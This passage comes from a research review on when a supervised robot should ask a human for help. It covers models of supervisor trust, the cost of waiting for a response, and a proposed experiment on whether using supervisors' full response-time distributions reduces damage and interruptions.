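This equals the 1 point for a request when b is about 0.73. The optimal policy also considers later trials, but it uses the same threshold. It asks for help with hard objects when b is 0.73 or less and never asks with easy ones. Planning ahead made almost no difference to the decision in this task.

In a second experiment with 18 people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with one that never asked (p = 0.0007). Never asking was a reasonable comparison because a hard attempt was worth an average of 1.02 points in the first experiment, slightly more than a request. The result suggests that accounting for the supervisor's trust can help even when asking and not asking are almost equally good on average.

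Asking for help may also restore trust, but this finding is less certain. The model's estimated chance of moving from low to high trust after a request in a hard trial is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17, so the data are compatible with no effect.

Mangalindan and colleagues assumed that a request always brings help and gave it the same value however long the help took. That was reasonable for supervisors who were watching the robot and had no other job. Suppose instead that each second of waiting subtracted 0.05 points and the supervisor took 7 seconds on average. A request would then be worth 0.65 points, and the one-trial threshold would fall from 0.73 to 0.18, so the robot would ask much less often. Any distribution of response times with the same average would give the same threshold, because an object on a shelf has no deadline.

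Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, came closer to a busy supervisor's situation by adding a target-tracking task. They modelled both trust and engagement and used them to plan the robot's requests. The resulting policy outperformed a baseline for most participants. Their model predicts whether a person will rely on the robot or interrupt it, but it does not predict response time.

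CSIRO's policy later used predictions of what help would achieve instead of estimates of the supervisor's trust. This avoids inferring a state of mind, but it leaves out how long the supervisor takes to respond. Akash and colleagues used ex-Gaussian distributions in a controller, but the controller chose how much information to show rather than when to ask.

### The comparison that is missing

To find out whether a response-time distribution improves requests, researchers would need to keep the robot, task, danger forecast, alert wording and penalties the same and change only how the robot allows for the supervisor's delay. The robot would assume one fixed delay for everyone in the first condition, each supervisor's average delay in the second, and each supervisor's full distribution of delays in the third.

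The comparison would also need a condition that adds a safety margin to the average response time. Engineers rarely plan for the average alone, so beating a rule based only on the average would prove little. This condition could follow *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), which proposes giving car drivers their predicted takeover time plus a buffer.

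Two invented supervisors, C (μ = 3, τ = 4) and D (μ = 6, τ = 1), illustrate what to expect in the earlier example, where damage occurs after 30 seconds. The third row uses the margin that suits C best.

| The robot allows for | Events with a request to C | Damage with C | Events with a request to D | Damage with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 5 s | 29% | 13.8% | 29% | 21.6% |
| The average, 7 s | 32% | 8.4% | 32% | 10.0% |
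| The average plus 16.3 s | 72% | 0.14% | 72% | Almost none |
| The full distribution | 72% | 0.14% | 43% | 0.02% |

Using the full distribution of response times to decide when to ask prevents nearly all the damage that occurs when robots use only the average. Compared with using the average plus a margin, it makes no difference for C but spares D about 40% of the requests. The practical advantage of the full distribution may therefore be fewer interruptions for reliable supervisors. If all the supervisors' response times had similar tails, adding a well-chosen margin to the average would work just as well.

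Researchers could start in simulation by replacing CSIRO's instant answers with fixed, average and ex-Gaussian delays and retraining the policy for each. That would show whether the delay changes the policy's choices. The task would need real deadlines as well as gradual losses, because without deadlines, modeling the full distribution adds little.

A trial with people would begin by measuring their response times. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton argued for reporting the full distribution because of its long tail. At the rate of the threshold alerts in CSIRO's trial, collecting 100 responses from each supervisor would take about an hour if the supervisor answered every alert. The researchers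 would need to record when supervisors start placing each waypoint, keep unanswered alerts in the data and vary the lead time.

The trial would also have to be large or allow more late answers than would be acceptable with a real robot. Twenty people with 17 events each provide 340 events. At a damage rate of 0.14%, those events would produce an average of about 0.5 damaged robots, too few to compare the rules. If the researchers set the penalties so that about one late answer in ten requests was acceptable, 300 requests would produce around 30 late answers. Damage could be simulated by stopping the robot safely and counting the event as a loss.
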